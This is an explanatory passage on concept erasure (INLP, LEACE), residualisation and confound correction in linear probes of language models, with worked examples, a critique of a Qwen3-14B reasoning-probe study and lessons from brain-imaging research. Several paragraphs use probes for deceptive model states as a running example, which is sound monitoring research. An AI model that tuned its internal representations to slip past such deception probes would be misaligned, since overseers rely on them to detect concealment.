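The repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), published in 2020. It stops when a newly trained linear classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Because the stopping point depends on trained classifiers, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups INLP with "predictive" methods rather than with methods defined by covariance.

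Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repetition with a single formula. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the feature:

E[h′ | feature present] = E[h′ | feature absent]

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that meets this condition, as measured by mean squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the direction associated with the feature, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a feature with two values, the formula reduces to

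h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·d] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

Here μ is the average of all the activations, Σ is their covariance, and d is the difference between the averages with and without the feature. LEACE measures the feature along w, the linear discriminant direction, but subtracts it along d.

Suppose d = (1, 2) and the noise in the two numbers is independent, with variances of 1 and 2. The discriminant direction is (1, 1). INLP removes that direction and leaves a difference of (1, 2) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). A second classifier can use this difference, and removing that classifier's direction too leaves nothing of the two-number vector. LEACE reduces the difference to (1, 2) − (3/3) × (1, 2) = (0, 0) in one step and keeps one dimension of other information.

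The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and only for the data used to fit the transformation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a fully trained linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data by construction. That value therefore doesn't show how a probe would perform on new data.

Erasure is harder when the feature and the state are correlated. Erasing "conceal" from the data with 90% agreement removes the average difference between prompts with and without the word, which includes part of the state's effect. If a′ is what remains of the state's effect, the word's remaining effect is −0.8a′. A classifier can still detect the word among deceptive answers alone, with the sign of its effect reversed. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the feature and state labels are associated, no transformation can hide the feature from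 linear classifiers both across the whole dataset and within each state label while keeping a linear signal for the state.

They saw both problems in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Erasing the tube across all the images made a collapsed lung harder to detect, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative removes the tube's effect within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. A deception researcher could likewise compare prompts with and without "conceal" separately among deceptive and honest answers, which requires examples of all four combinations.

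### One dataset for each kind of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied residualisation to data in which two-thirds of the combinations of reasoning type and benchmark were empty. They were testing whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They used 250 tasks each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

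A linear probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length. On the residuals, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

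The fall follows from the labels alone. Let m_k be the average activation vector for benchmark k. A least-squares regression that includes the benchmark leaves residuals that average zero within each benchmark. With the benchmark as the only predictor, the residual of task i is

r_i = h_i − m_k

Every task from benchmark k has reasoning label k, so the three labels have the same average residual. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess on these data. With a ridge penalty of 1 and 250 tasks per benchmark, about 0.4% of the original difference between the label averages remains. Adding option count and response length to the regression doesn't restore any of the difference that was removed.

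The same would happen with a label that the model certainly represents, such as language. If the three datasets were in English, French and Japanese, regressing out the dataset would reduce a linear probe for language to chance. In the study, a probe for the benchmark itself also fell from 100% to about 33.5%. The experiment therefore can't show that the original separation was entirely due to format, or that any of it was due to reasoning.

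Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark in the regression may remove real signal, and suggest regressing out only the option count and response length. In their other results, a probe separated LogiQA from ARC tasks almost perfectly even though both have four options, so option count is unlikely to explain everything. The probe could have used subject matter, vocabulary or the kind of reasoning.

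One of the reported controls also looks wrong. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is what it would get by giving every task the same label. But all the abductive tasks have two options and all the others have four, so a classifier could get 500 of the 750 tasks right (66.7%) by labeling every two-option task abductive and every four-option task deductive.

The steering test adds little evidence. On at most 15 tasks that Qwen had answered wrongly, the researchers steered it along the difference between two of the average activations. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions, a difference of about one task. Five random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. To reach p < 0.05, the chosen direction would have had to beat all 20. Even a larger effect would have been ambiguous,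 because the direction combines differences in reasoning with differences between benchmarks.

The researchers also compared Qwen's written answers with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The best match was the intended kind 42.5% of the time. They treat this as close to chance, but with 750 tasks it is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%. Benchmark style could explain this difference too.

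Better evidence would come from tasks that use the same material for all three kinds of reasoning. A deductive task might state that every loaf baked before six is rye and ask about a loaf baked at five. An inductive task could list several early loaves that were rye and ask about the next one, and an abductive task could ask why a particular loaf is rye. If each subject occurred with each kind of reasoning and every task had the same number of options, neither the subject nor the number of options would predict the label.

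### Lessons from brain imaging

Researchers who train classifiers on brain scans met this problem earlier. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, warned that such classifiers can pick up confounds that older methods eliminate. In their case study, the classifier had to identify which of two rules a person was applying, but reaction times differed between the rules. Snoek and colleagues recount that regressing out reaction time eliminated above-chance accuracy in many parts of the brain.

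Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) argue in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* that classifiers are more sensitive to confounds than comparisons of average activity because accuracy has no direction. Suppose one volunteer is slower with rule A and another with rule B, and slower trials produce more activity. The difference in activity between the rules cancels out when averaged over both people, but a separate classifier for each person can use it, so average accuracy is above chance. AUROCs below 0.5 can likewise cancel those above it, but a researcher who fits a new probe for every model or dataset loses this protection against confounds.

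In a passage quoted in Discover's *fMRI more voxels more problems*, Todd and colleagues object only to saying that a brain region represents some information because a classifier can decode it, not to saying that the region can predict a behaviour.

Snoek and colleagues compared three ways to correct for a confound, using brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The classifier had to identify each person's gender, and the confound was brain size, because men have larger brains on average. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.63 with gender, so it varies partly independently of gender.

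The first correction, discarding people until brain size no longer correlated with gender, inflated accuracy. In simulations, the people discarded tended to be hard to classify. Discarding data also leaves fewer examples and can narrow their range. *Confounds in neuroimaging* notes, for a similar case, that matching men and women on physical strength would exclude many of the strongest and weakest people. A researcher who balances answer length by deleting prompts from a finished dataset could face the same problems. Writing new prompts for the missing cells avoids them.

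Regressing out brain size over the whole dataset had the opposite effect, making accuracy too low and sometimes significantly below chance. The regression used the test examples as well as the training examples, and it left less association between the scans and gender than chance alone would produce.

An extreme case shows how this can reverse a classifier. Suppose the confound matches the label exactly, so that after the regression the ten women in a small dataset average zero on some measurement. If the eight women in the training set happen to average +0.1, the two in the test set must average −0.4. The classifier learns from the training set that women score high, but the women in the test set score low. An AUROC below 0.5 after residualisation may therefore come from the correction rather than the model.

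The third correction repeats the regression within each round of cross-validation. The researcher estimates B from the training examples alone and uses it to correct both the training and the test examples. In the simulations and the real scans, this correction removed the downward bias and gave plausible accuracies. Snoek and colleagues concluded that it was the only method they tested that controlled for the confound properly. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* follows this procedure and then tests the classifier on a separate group of people.

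Correcting within folds still can't separate variables that coincide. In a study cited by Snoek and colleagues, Kostro and colleagues classified Huntington's disease from scans made on different scanners. Controlling for the scanner lowered accuracy substantially, but only when scanner and disease were correlated. If every patient had been in one scanner and every healthy volunteer in another, no correction could have separated the effect of the disease from that of the scanner.

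A researcher can check for this before doing any calculation by counting the examples in each combination of state and surface feature. If the combinations where the state and the feature disagree contain enough examples, residualisation or erasure can help. If those combinations are empty, only new data can separate the state from the confound.
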